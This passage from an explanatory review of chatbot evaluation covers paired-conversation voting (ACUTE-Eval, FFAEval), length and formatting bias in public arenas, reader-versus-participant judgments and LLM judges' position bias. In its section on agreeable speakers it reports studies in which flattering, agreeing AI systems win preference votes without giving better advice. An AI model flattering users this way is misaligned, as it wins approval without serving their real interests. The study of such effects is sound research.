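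Dollar figures from different studies are not comparable unless the pay is similar. Ji and colleagues report that a full run of their method cost no more than $250, far less than anything in Finch's study. But they paid workers only about $1.50 an hour, based on $0.99 for six conversations that took an average of 6.7 minutes each. At Finch's pay rate, the 1,525 conversations in the first run would have cost around $3,400.

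Researchers can also save time by testing many chatbots in the same conversation. In the method that Ma, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *FFAEVAL*, propose, a person sends a message to all the chatbots at once and picks the best reply. That reply then becomes part of every chatbot's history. The researchers timed how long students needed to evaluate 2,000 replies from five English-language chatbots:

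| Method | Time | Correlation with detailed ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of all replies (FFAEval) | 250 minutes | 0.98 |
| Ranking single replies | 415 minutes | 0.84 |
| Scoring conversations in detail | 530 minutes | – |
| Chatting with two chatbots side by side, then voting | 665 minutes | 0.55 |

Ma and colleagues did not test ACUTE-Eval. The last method in the table is the closest to it, but it takes so long because its voters hold both conversations themselves. Its low correlation was calculated from only five chatbots, and it ordered two of the ten pairs differently from the ratings. On five Chinese chatbots, its correlation was 0.84.

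Ma's study treats detailed ratings as correct, whereas Li and colleagues took it as a sign that votes were better when votes found differences and ratings didn't. Neither team had an independent measure of quality. By Ma's standard, the 2019 result for the Interesting model would count against ACUTE-Eval instead of for it.

The shared history also has a drawback. Each chatbot continues a conversation that the others partly wrote, so a chatbot that tends to repeat itself may never get the chance to do so during the test, and its users would discover the problem only later. Per-turn choice has the same weakness. But without the shared history, a chatbot whose reply lost would have to answer a message about something it never wrote. When the researchers removed the shared history from their Chinese test, the correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.88. Like Spot the Bot, FFAEval also can't use stored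 logs.

All of these studies used chatbots from 2023 or earlier, many of which repeated themselves or wrote nonsense. Current models make such mistakes less often, so a method's ability to catch them may matter less now. Longer replies also slow ACUTE-Eval down because each judge has to read two whole conversations, whereas rating a finished conversation takes about as long whether the model wrote 100 words or 1,000. For a model that writes several paragraphs per reply, an ACUTE-Eval vote would take several minutes, compared with 67 seconds for BlenderBot.

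## What wins votes and what a reader of the log misses

A minimum reply length gave BlenderBot one of its clearest self-chat wins. Roller and colleagues required replies of at least 20 tokens, and this version beat the same model without the rule by 83 to 17. They also tried other minimums, including two versions in which a separate program trained on human conversations predicted how long the next reply should be and set the minimum to match.

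| Minimum reply length | Win rate against no minimum |
|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 52% |
| 10 tokens | 68% |
| 20 tokens | 83% |
| 40 tokens | 82% |
| Predicted: 5, 10, 15 or 20 tokens | 69% |
| Predicted: 10, 20, 30 or 40 tokens | 81% |

Every result except the first was statistically significant. In chats with people, the model with no minimum reply length averaged 9.5 tokens per reply, so a minimum of 5 probably made little difference. With a minimum of 20, replies averaged 21.3 tokens because the model often stopped as soon as it reached the minimum.

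The longer replies may have won votes because they were better. A nine-token reply has room for little more than "That sounds like fun, what do you do?", while a twenty-token reply can also include a detail about the speaker or a reaction to what the partner wrote. The length rule also helped when the partners were human, and not only on the long-conversation question. Against Meena, it raised the win rate on sounding human from 46% to 65%. The longer replies were also closer in length to what people write.

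The other explanation is that the screen shows the conversations side by side, which makes their lengths easy to compare. A judge may take length as a sign of effort or interest without reading closely.

The table doesn't show whether judges simply prefer longer replies. Raising the minimum from 20 to 40 tokens won no more votes, so judges were not rewarding every extra word. But a judge who always picks whoever writes more would choose either version over one that writes nine tokens. Comparing the two minimums directly would have been more informative. Roller and colleagues warn that a bot with very long replies seems to waffle and not listen, but at 40 tokens this had not yet reduced its votes against the version with no minimum.

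Length can't be the only thing that judges noticed, because the fine-tuned BlenderBot did much better against Meena than the one trained only on Reddit, although both appear to have had the 20-token minimum. Judges could still have cast some votes based on length alone, and the 2022 comparison of five methods doesn't rule this out either.

An experiment would have to change length and content separately, which is easy with stored logs. Researchers could pad a model's ten-token replies to twenty with filler such as "well, I have to say that", then ask judges to choose between the padded and original versions. If judges preferred the padded version, that would show that length wins votes by itself. Researchers could also cut twenty-token replies to ten while keeping every detail. If judges cared only about content, their votes between the cut and original versions would split about evenly.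 The partner's messages would still make sense after either edit, because the replies would mean the same thing.

Showing half the judges the two conversations on separate pages, one after the other, would test whether the side-by-side layout makes length too easy to notice. If it does, the model that writes more should win by a smaller margin with those judges.

### Length and formatting on public leaderboards

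The same question arises with current models in public arenas such as Chatbot Arena. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, an arena that the French government runs. They extended the Bradley–Terry model with terms for style. If *P* is the probability that model A wins,

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *β<sub>A</sub>* − *β<sub>B</sub>* + Σ *γ<sub>f</sub>* Δ*<sub>f</sub>*

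Here *β* is the logarithm of a model's strength. Δ*<sub>f</sub>* is the difference, in standard deviations, between the two answers in some feature *f*, such as length. *γ<sub>f</sub>* measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning after accounting for everything else in the formula.

| Feature | Change in the odds of winning per standard deviation | Win rate this implies between equal models |
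|---|---|---|
| Variety of vocabulary | +16.8% | 53.9% |
| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emoji | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists (not significant) | +1.7% | 50.4% |

These effects are far smaller than the 83–17 result, but the answers were much longer than BlenderBot's, with a median of 691 tokens. Length mattered more among the shorter answers, where one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among the longer ones. BlenderBot's results followed a similar pattern at shorter lengths, with large gains up to 20 tokens and none after that.

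The French votes also leave open whether voters reward length and formatting themselves or the quality that may come with them. A longer answer may be more complete, and a stronger model may organise its answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues want arenas to vary the formatting at random while keeping the content fixed. ACUTE-Eval researchers could easily do this by removing bold formatting from a random half of their logs before judges see them.

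Leaderboards have tried to correct for style statistically, by fitting a formula like the one above and ranking the models by *β* alone. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for length and formatting on Chatbot Arena. Arena, as the project is now called, reports that GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini then dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added corrections for the number of emoji and how positive or negative an answer sounded. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that also corrects for loading time, since people may prefer whichever model answers faster.

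On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, the correction moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. People who already thought GPT-5.3 was the better model will find the corrected ranking more believable, but their opinion isn't independent evidence that the ranking is right.

Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with benchmarks that don't use human votes. For 38 models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such benchmarks, the correlation was 0.72 with the raw ranking, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after also correcting for length and language. The formatting correction lowered the correlation on all seven benchmarks they checked, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. They recommend publishing both the raw and corrected rankings. This seems right, because correcting for length also removes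 any real quality that comes with it.

A correction of this kind wouldn't rescue a single ACUTE-Eval matchup. Even if length were unrelated to everything else, detecting an effect as small as 8.3% with 80% power would take about

(5.6 / ln 1.083)² ≈ 4,900 votes

A larger effect takes fewer votes to detect, but a preference for length can still be impossible to separate from a preference for the model. When one BlenderBot averages 21 tokens and the other 9, the same model is longer in nearly every pair, so no formula can separate the two preferences. Arenas can try to because they have over a hundred models whose answers vary in length.

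### Agreeable speakers

BlenderBot tended to agree with whatever its partner liked, and newer studies show that people enjoy this. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short chats with three AI systems. One flattered and agreed with them, one was neutral and one challenged them. Afterward, 54.6% said they would most want to keep talking to the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it often said that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than people who chose the other systems to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

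That question is nearly the same as ACUTE-Eval's question about a long conversation. If an agreeable model wins on it, the result is valid, because people do want to keep talking to the model, but the vote isn't evidence that its advice is good. Flattery may sway readers of a log less than participants, because it is aimed at someone else, though the study didn't test this.

Votes don't always reward agreement, and they should reward it when the person is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the preferred replies in Chatbot Arena and two other collections of human preferences were somewhat more validating on average, but many pairs tied, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreeing was appropriate.

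### One change with two effects

Roller and colleagues' attempt to cure BlenderBot of its stock phrases shows how much a single vote can hide. During training, they kept a running count of the phrases the model produced and penalised words that continued a phrase more common in its output than in human replies. The penalty for giving such a word probability *p* is

−log(1 − *p*)

which is close to zero when *p* is small and grows steeply as *p* approaches 1. The model therefore learns to avoid the phrase without losing the ability to use it.

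| Test | Standard BlenderBot | Trained against stock phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding human, against Meena | 65% | 70% |
| Long conversation, against Meena | 75% | 64% |
| Long conversation, against Google employees | 49% | 48% |
| Long conversation, against each other in self-chat | 46% | 54% |

The training may have made the model seem more human, but it does not appear to have made it more engaging. Against Meena, the model's share of votes rose from 65% to 70% on humanness and fell from 75% to 64% on engagingness. If each matchup had about 140 votes, the rise could easily be chance (*p* ≈ 0.4) and the fall is borderline (*p* ≈ 0.04). The other two tests show no clear loss.

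Stock phrases are hard to notice in a single short log, so removing them may have gained few votes for engagingness. It may even have lost some, because many of the phrases were questions. The model's uses of "What do you" fell from 57 to 20 in the same number of messages. People used the phrase only 6 times, so asking less often makes the model more like a person. But a speaker who keeps asking about your life seems interested in you, and some judges may have found the model less engaging when it asked less.

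A vote records only the balance of such effects. Suppose fresher wording adds 0.3 to the log-odds of winning and asking fewer questions subtracts 0.3. The win rate stays at 50%, and the developer concludes that the training did nothing. Asking evaluators separately which speaker sounds more human can reveal part of the problem, because the same change may affect their answer to each evaluation question differently. A more direct check is to count the questions the model asks in the logs, then train a version that varies its wording but asks as many questions as before.

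### Readers and participants

In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can spot an AI when they only read the conversation, as ACUTE-Eval judges do. They used 500 transcripts from an earlier Turing test. The one answering questions was a human in half of them and an AI in the other half. Each of 109 university students read 50 transcripts and decided whether the one answering was a person.

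The original interrogators had been right about 64.8% of these speakers, while the readers were right about 48.6%, slightly below chance. Readers judged the best version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time and actual people to be human 58.2% of the time. The interrogators had judged that version of GPT-4 to be human about half the time. Since half the speakers were people, the readers' overall score implies that they mistook the AI systems for humans about 61% of the time. But they correctly identified ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot, as a machine 85% of the time.

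The comparison is less certain because the interrogators had joined through social media, while the readers were undergraduates earning course credit. Rathi and colleagues point out that the two groups were about equally good at recognising people and ELIZA, and that readers did worse only on the GPT models. This suggests that reading itself made the task harder, though the students may also have put in less effort over 50 transcripts. A cleaner experiment would recruit one group and randomly assign people to chat or read.

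Readers were at a disadvantage because they couldn't ask their own questions or see how long a reply took. They judged longer transcripts less accurately. Rathi and colleagues suspect this is because interrogators could stop as soon as they were sure, so short transcripts often contained the decisive clue. ACUTE-Eval logs probably contain fewer such clues, because the partner is usually making small talk rather than trying to expose a machine.

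Judges may make mistakes like these because the text contains almost nothing that distinguishes a model from a person, or because they miss clues that are there. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026) separates these two causes in experiments with more than 3,800 human interrogators, and reports that people found it harder to extract the distinguishing information from GPT-5's replies than from GPT-4's. Careful reading will therefore help less as models improve.

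A reader who can't tell which speaker is a machine might still be able to judge which was better to talk to. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (Numaya, Moriya and colleagues, 2025) tests this more closely. Crowdworkers chatted with GPT-4o or a Llama model for about ten turns each, then rated their preference for the conversation from 1 to 5. For 96 of these chats, three outsiders read the log and answered the same questions as if they were the user.

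In chats about an emotional experience, users' and outsiders' preference ratings correlated at only 0.14, which was not significant. In chats about a topic from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.35. In one example, a user was excited about moving out west, and the model replied with enthusiasm and asked how they felt. Outsiders gave the conversation an average rating of 3.67, but the user gave it 1.

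Part of this gap is noise, because the outsiders often disagreed with each other. Their agreement was below 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If the reliability of one outsider's rating is 0.25, the average of three has a reliability of

3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.5

and its correlation with a perfect measure of the user's opinion could be at most √0.5, or about 0.71. The actual correlations are well below that. The true reliability may be lower, though, and users' own ratings are noisy too, so these figures can't show exactly how much a reader misses.

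Participants don't always agree with their own earlier choices. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) had people chat with AI models about subjects ranging from hobbies to money. At each turn, they compared the model's reply, its second attempt and a reply they had drafted themselves. In a pilot with seven of these conversations, three readers tried to predict the participants' choices and were right 50%, 63% and 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One of the readers had been the participant in one of the conversations and, weeks later, matched only 60% of their own original choices.

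Some qualities are harder to judge from a log than others. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, had crowdworkers rate 18 qualities of 200 conversations about films. With about five readers per conversation, the reliability of the average rating was 0.69 for satisfaction but only 0.41 for humanness. By the same formula as above, reaching 0.75 would take about 7 readers for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. Humanness may be easier to judge than this result suggests, because both speakers in every conversation were people and there was little real difference to detect.

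ACUTE-Eval can tolerate random misreadings, which only shrink the winner's lead, as random clicking does. Systematic misreadings are more serious.

*A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, a 2025 study of customer-service chats, compares the emotions that participants reported with the labels outsiders gave their messages. Outsiders often saw gratitude that the participants hadn't reported, possibly because of phrases like "thank you", and sometimes labeled annoyed participants as neutral. An ACUTE-Eval judge could likewise mistake a partner's politeness for enjoyment. That would help a model whose faults annoy people without making them complain.

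### Voting on your own exchange

Arenas avoid many of these problems because the voter takes part in the conversation. On Compar:IA, people write a prompt, read two answers, and can continue for several turns before choosing a winner or declaring a tie. They learn the models' names only after voting. Voters know what they wanted from the answer, so they don't have to guess how someone else felt about it, and they can ask about any claim that looks doubtful. Both models also get the same person and the same opening message, so neither benefits from a wittier partner or an easier topic.

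Most voters see very little conversation before they vote. In the French data, 88.7% of votes came after a single message. These voters compared single replies, so they missed the repetition and forgetting that an ACUTE-Eval judge has some chance of noticing over 14 turns.

Appearance may also matter more in short exchanges. When Zilinskas and colleagues looked only at formatting, one standard deviation more bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds of winning after one message and 7.4% higher odds after several. The associations for length and vocabulary changed much less. Bold text plausibly matters less once a voter has more to judge by, but people chose whether to continue, and those who did may have differed in other ways.

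Arenas also have less control than ACUTE-Eval over who votes and how carefully. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French arena, acknowledges that some users may not read both answers, or may rely on length, tone or formatting. The published data contains no user identifiers, so nobody can check whether a few users cast a large share of the votes. In 19% of the votes, the user had chosen which models to compare. Researchers using ACUTE-Eval can screen their judges, limit the votes per person and decide the matchups in advance.

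Companies have a strong incentive to do well on public leaderboards. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) investigates undisclosed private testing and selective reporting of scores on Chatbot Arena. A company that reports only its best score can gain even if all the versions it tested are equally good. If it tests ten versions and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 15 points too high on average. Selective reporting is also a risk with ACUTE-Eval, but researchers can at least keep their logs for others to check.

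Arenas also can't reuse stored conversations in new matchups, because the voter has to see both models answer the same prompt.

Scale AI runs a variation in which the comparison appears inside a user's ongoing chat. After the vote, the interface nudges the user to continue with the model they preferred. This resembles per-turn choice and gives voters a practical reason to choose well. But the model can change several times in one conversation, so a vote on a late reply may partly reflect what an earlier model wrote.

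The studies of readers above compared ratings of single chats, choices between single replies, or guesses about who was human, so they don't show whether participants and readers would put the same model first. To measure how much reading changes the result, researchers could have each participant hold a full conversation with both models and vote, then show both logs to several outsiders and ask them the same question.

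## Language models as judges of paired conversations

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads and votes in place of a person. Researchers paste both transcripts into a prompt, label them A and B, and add the question. The model replies with a letter, sometimes after writing out its reasons. For ACUTE-Eval, the prompt would also tell the model to judge one speaker in each conversation and ignore the quality of the other.

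The main attraction of language models as judges is that they are cheaper than people. In *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), each comparison of two conversations cost about $0.0023 when the judge was Gemma 4 31B, a fairly small open model. At that rate, 140 votes cost 32 cents, while 140 human votes cost about $52 if people take 67 seconds per vote and earn $20 an hour.

But those 140 votes all come from one judge, which defeats the purpose of Li and colleagues' limit on votes per worker. Extra votes make the judge's estimate of the win rate more precise, but no closer to the win rate people would give.

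### Running each pair in both orders

Researchers usually show an LLM judge each pair twice, swapping the order of the conversations the second time. If the judge picks the same conversation both times, the vote is usable. If it answers "A" both times, it has picked a different conversation each time, so its answer depended on position. Researchers can count such a pair as a tie, which pulls the win rate towards 50%, or drop it, which leaves mostly the easier pairs.

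Position bias puts a ceiling on accuracy. If a judge sees every pair in both orders and picks the first conversation a fraction *f* of the time, where *f* is at least half, it can be right at most

1.5 − *f*

of the time. A judge that picks the first conversation 90% of the time therefore can't be right more than 60% of the time, however well it understands what it reads.

Human judges can also favour one side of the screen, but some models favour one position far more strongly. When *BayesJudge* (2026) tested models on pairs of summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on 908 pairs when the order changed. It chose the second summary both times on 794 of these and the first both times on only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict on 142 pairs and leaned much less towards the second summary. *DIAL* (2026) cites earlier work showing that the effect also varies with the task and with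 how close the comparison is, so researchers can't assume that a judge with little bias on summaries will have little bias on conversations.

### Strangers who rated their own conversations

In *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026) tested four models on CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers. The strangers had to talk for at least 25 minutes and then filled in a long survey about how the conversation went. The researchers turned the answers into a success score from 0 to 1 for 1,636 of the conversations. They classed 91 as highly successful and 35 as unsuccessful, with the rest in between.

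The researchers built an easy test and a hard one. The easy test paired every highly successful conversation with every unsuccessful one, giving 91 × 35 = 3,185 extreme pairs. The hard test used 1,000 ordinary pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1. The models also scored each conversation on its own from 0 to 10, and the researchers checked how often the better conversation got the higher score. The table shows how often each method was right when the models read transcripts.

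| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored separately | Ordinary pairs, compared | Extreme pairs, scored separately | Extreme pairs, compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 62.8% | 64.8% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 59.8% | 61.3% | 71.4% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 66.4% | 52.2% | 94.3% | 55.0% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 63.5% | 50.0% | 73.4% | 50.0% |
| Always choosing the longer transcript | – | 61.3% | – | 83.2% |

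When comparing two conversations, Qwen2.5 and Phi-4 picked the first around 90% of the time, so they could do little better than chance. Qwen2.5 was right on 94.3% of extreme pairs when it scored the conversations separately, so it could evidently tell a good one from a bad one, but it lost nearly all of that ability when it read both together. The problem may be milder with ACUTE-Eval's 14-turn logs, because CANDOR transcripts are very long.

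Qwen3.5 was the best at comparing conversations, but it did about as well when it scored them one at a time. On ordinary pairs, it beat the length rule by only 3.5 points. That lead is uncertain with 1,000 pairs, and the researchers reported the best of several prompts for each model, which slightly inflates the models' scores. The extreme pairs also provide less information than the same number of independent pairs would. Each unsuccessful conversation appears in 91 of them, so misjudging one could change the result by almost 3 points.

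Length is probably evidence of enjoyment in CANDOR, since people who like a conversation have a reason to continue past the 25 minutes. A judge can therefore score well there by rewarding length and still be useless on conversations where length isn't a sign of enjoyment.

The low scores on ordinary pairs may also be due more to the difficulty of judging a chat by reading it than to weaknesses in language models. The correct answers come from the participants, and human outsiders often disagree with participants about how enjoyable a chat was. Züfle and colleagues don't report how accurate human readers are on CANDOR, so 65% could be close to the best any reader can do.

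Scoring conversations separately avoids position bias, but it brings back the problem that one judge's 7 may be another's 5. Züfle and colleagues address this with a fixed set of 32 CANDOR conversations that every new judge scores first. If the judge's scores on that set have mean *μ<sub>m</sub>* and standard deviation *σ<sub>m</sub>*, and the human scores have *μ<sub>h</sub>* and *σ<sub>h</sub>*, a raw score *c* becomes

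*μ<sub>h</sub>* + *σ<sub>h</sub>*(*c* − *μ<sub>m</sub>*) / *σ<sub>m</sub>*

This puts different judges on the same scale, so researchers can compare a paper's scores with those from an older judge. It doesn't change the order in which a judge ranks conversations, so it can't improve a poor judge's rankings.

### Five versions of the same phone call

Züfle and colleagues also released the Voice Arena Goal Dataset, 200 phone calls in which a person either books a flight for two people or reschedules one passenger. The person talks to one of four AI systems (from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Inworld) or to a human agent. Callers carried out each of 40 tasks, which differ in details such as the route and date, once with each of the five agents. People then compared the five calls for each task in pairs, judging which agent handled the task better and which sounded more human. They made 1,606 judgments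 on 397 pairs.

Repeating the task makes these comparisons fairer than pairing unrelated chats. Suppose that the quality of a call is the sum of the system's own quality *m*, the easiness of the task, and luck, and that the last two vary with standard deviations *σ<sub>t</sub>* and *σ<sub>e</sub>*. If the two calls involve unrelated tasks, system A has the better call with probability

Φ((*m<sub>A</sub>* − *m<sub>B</sub>*) / √(2*σ<sub>e</sub>*² + 2*σ<sub>t</sub>*²))

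with Φ again the cumulative normal distribution. If both calls involve the same task, its easiness cancels out and the *σ<sub>t</sub>* term disappears. As an invented example, let system A be better by 0.5 and let both standard deviations be 1. System A then wins 60% of unrelated pairs and 64% of matched pairs. This looks like a small gain, but it halves the number of votes needed for 80% power, from about 200 to about 100. A pair of matched calls also can't favour a system merely because it got the easier booking. The caller's mood and wording can still vary, and two kinds of flight booking say little about small talk.

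The table shows how often different judges agreed with the majority of human raters, leaving out pairs on which the raters tied.

| Judge | Handling the task | Sounding human |
|---|---|---|
| One human rater, against the others | 84.2% | 86.7% |
| Always choosing the shorter call | 65.0% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, transcript | 64.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, transcript | 52.2% | 54.2% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal, audio | 49.5% | 67.2% |
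| Qwen3-Omni-30B, audio | 38.4% | 37.9% |

Most of the LLM judges did no better than the rule based on call duration, and none came close to the human raters. This is stronger evidence against LLM judges than the CANDOR results, because here the correct answers come from other outsiders and the human raters clearly could do the task. But the human figures somewhat overstate how well people did, because raters tied on about a third of the pairs for the task question and a quarter for humanness, and those were presumably the hardest pairs.

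The length rule is also reversed here. A longer conversation was a good sign in CANDOR, but a booking call that runs long has probably gone wrong. Always choosing the longer call would be right about 35% of the time on the task and 40% on humanness, close to Qwen3-Omni's results from audio. That model may just have been choosing the longer call, though the study didn't test this.

Transcription is another source of error. Qwen2.5's 64.7% accuracy on the task question is an average over two speech-recognition programs, and its accuracy differed by about 17 points between them. Depending on the program, a researcher who used only one could have concluded that the judge was fairly good or barely better than guessing.

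### Studies in which models and people largely agree

Other studies are more favourable. In *Mem-PAL*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2025) built an assistant that remembers a user's earlier conversations and activity, and compared it with one that had no access to earlier sessions. A simulated user talked to both about the same topics. GPT-4-turbo scored each pair of dialogues six times, three in each order, and the assistant with the higher average won. Two students judged 80 of the same pairs.

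| Question | Judge | Memory assistant won | Tie | Memory assistant lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding what the user needs | GPT-4-turbo | 45 | 4 | 31 |
| | People | 31 | 26 | 23 |
| Understanding the user's preferences | GPT-4-turbo | 44 | 1 | 35 |
| | People | 41 | 11 | 28 |

People declared far more ties than GPT-4-turbo, mainly because the model's verdicts came from averages of six scores, and two averages are rarely exactly equal. Huang and colleagues suggest treating small differences as ties. When ties are excluded, the memory assistant's win rate on the first question was 59% according to GPT-4-turbo and 57% according to people. On the second question, the rates were 56% and 59%, respectively.

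Agreement on individual pairs was weaker. When GPT-4-turbo and the people both named a winner, their kappa was 0.54 for needs and 0.62 for preferences. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, as Krippendorff's alpha does, and these values correspond to agreeing on roughly 78% and 81% of the pairs. Many of the disagreements cancelled out in the totals. This level of agreement is good enough for comparing two systems, provided that the judge's errors don't consistently favour one of them.

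*Dialogue SWE-Bench* (2026) shows the same pattern for dialogues with coding assistants. On coherence, the LLM judge's ratings had a kappa of only 0.51 with human ratings. But when people had rated two systems significantly differently, the judge ranked them in the same order as people did 84.3% of the time. On naturalness, kappa was 0.70 and the judge matched the human order for every such pair.

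Agreement can be higher still when the question is narrow. In *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), model judges checked spoken replies against written criteria, and the best model's agreement with people reached a kappa of 0.87. *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026) asked for ratings of qualities such as safety and following instructions. GPT-5's agreement with people was 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 between people, though on only 37 conversations. ACUTE-Eval's question about a long conversation is much more open, so these results may not apply to it.

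### Evaluators trained to compare dialogues

Researchers can also train a small model for the job. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, had five large models compare about 11,000 pairs of dialogues. They kept only pairs on which all five gave consistent verdicts in both orders, and limited the difference in length between the two assistants' replies to ten words. They then trained an evaluator, MTDEval, to give each dialogue a score *s*. The probability that dialogue B is better than dialogue A is

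Φ((*s<sub>B</sub>* − *s<sub>A</sub>*) / (√2 *σ*))

where *σ* reflects the uncertainty in each score. MTDEval scores each dialogue separately, so the order can't affect the result. The training also estimates how reliable each of the five judges is and gives the better ones more influence.

In one test of MTDEval, students chatted with two chatbots about everyday subjects, and five language researchers judged the conversations. On pairs with a clear winner, MTDEval's choices matched theirs 81.9% of the time, compared with 78% to 81% for GPT-4o, Grok-3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. With at most 300 pairs, that lead could be due to chance. MTDEval's speed is a more certain advantage, as each comparison takes 0.19 seconds on two consumer graphics cards.

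Training an evaluator on the votes of several judges removes errors that only one of them makes, but not errors they share. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) found that three recent models agreed with each other on about 80% of choices between single replies, but with people on only about 70%. The three models therefore probably share some mistakes, which an evaluator trained on their votes would also learn.

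### Do stronger models judge better?

The four models that Züfle and colleagues tested are small, with at most 30 billion parameters, and none was among the leading models of 2026. *RankJudge* suggests that this matters a lot. It pairs conversations about the same document, one with a single planted flaw, such as the assistant contradicting itself or forgetting an earlier instruction. The judge has to identify the better conversation, the turn with the flaw and the kind of flaw.

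Tang, Liu and colleagues rated 21 judges by expressing their Bradley–Terry strengths on the Elo scale. A 400-point lead on this scale means ten times the odds of success on the same pair. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rating, 1,959, while Qwen3.5-35B, from the same family as the best judge on CANDOR, had 1,373. On a pair that Qwen3.5-35B would get right half the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro should succeed about 97% of the time.

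Newer models were not always better judges. Claude Opus 4.7 did worse than Opus 4.6, and four rewritten prompts failed to close the gap. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each ranked higher when judging conversations they had generated themselves. GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh when Opus 4.7 generated the conversations instead, while Opus 4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The researchers call this self-preference, but one model had written both conversations in each pair, so a preference for its own style wouldn't have helped it choose between them. Each model may have been better at spotting flaws it had introduced itself.

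Strong models can disagree about which of two speakers is better, a question that, unlike finding a planted flaw, may have no right answer. *TIDES* (2026) compared continuations of team meetings written by an ordinary model and by a version trained on such meetings. People generally preferred the ordinary model. GPT-5.4 also favored it, giving it 72.5% of votes in one matchup, but Claude Opus 4.6 gave it 45.0% and the trained version 54.2%, so a researcher who used Opus alone would have picked the version people generally liked less.

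### When one of the speakers is human

LLM judges may also rank human speakers lower than human judges do. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared replies in spoken conversations from ten AI systems and from people. Human judges ranked the people fifth of the 11, while Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them ninth, GPT-4o Realtime tenth and Qwen-Omni-Turbo last, though some of these ratings were very close. In an ACUTE-Eval comparison between a chatbot and people, such a judge could make the chatbot look closer to human level than it is.

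In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the humanness question. They gave them 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's Turing tests and asked which transcript in each pair had a human witness. As in ACUTE-Eval, the judge had to ignore the other speaker. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 77.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 75.9%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen-3.6-35b did slightly worse than guessing. The people who had held the conversations were right 54.6% of the time.

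Opus is clearly better at identifying the real person, but ACUTE-Eval is meant to measure which speaker people think *sounds* more human. When the AI had a persona prompt, the human interrogators picked the real person only 39.9% of the time, while Opus did so 59.0% of the time. On the humanness question, the AI would therefore have won by about 60 to 40 with people as judges and lost by almost the same margin with Opus as the judge.
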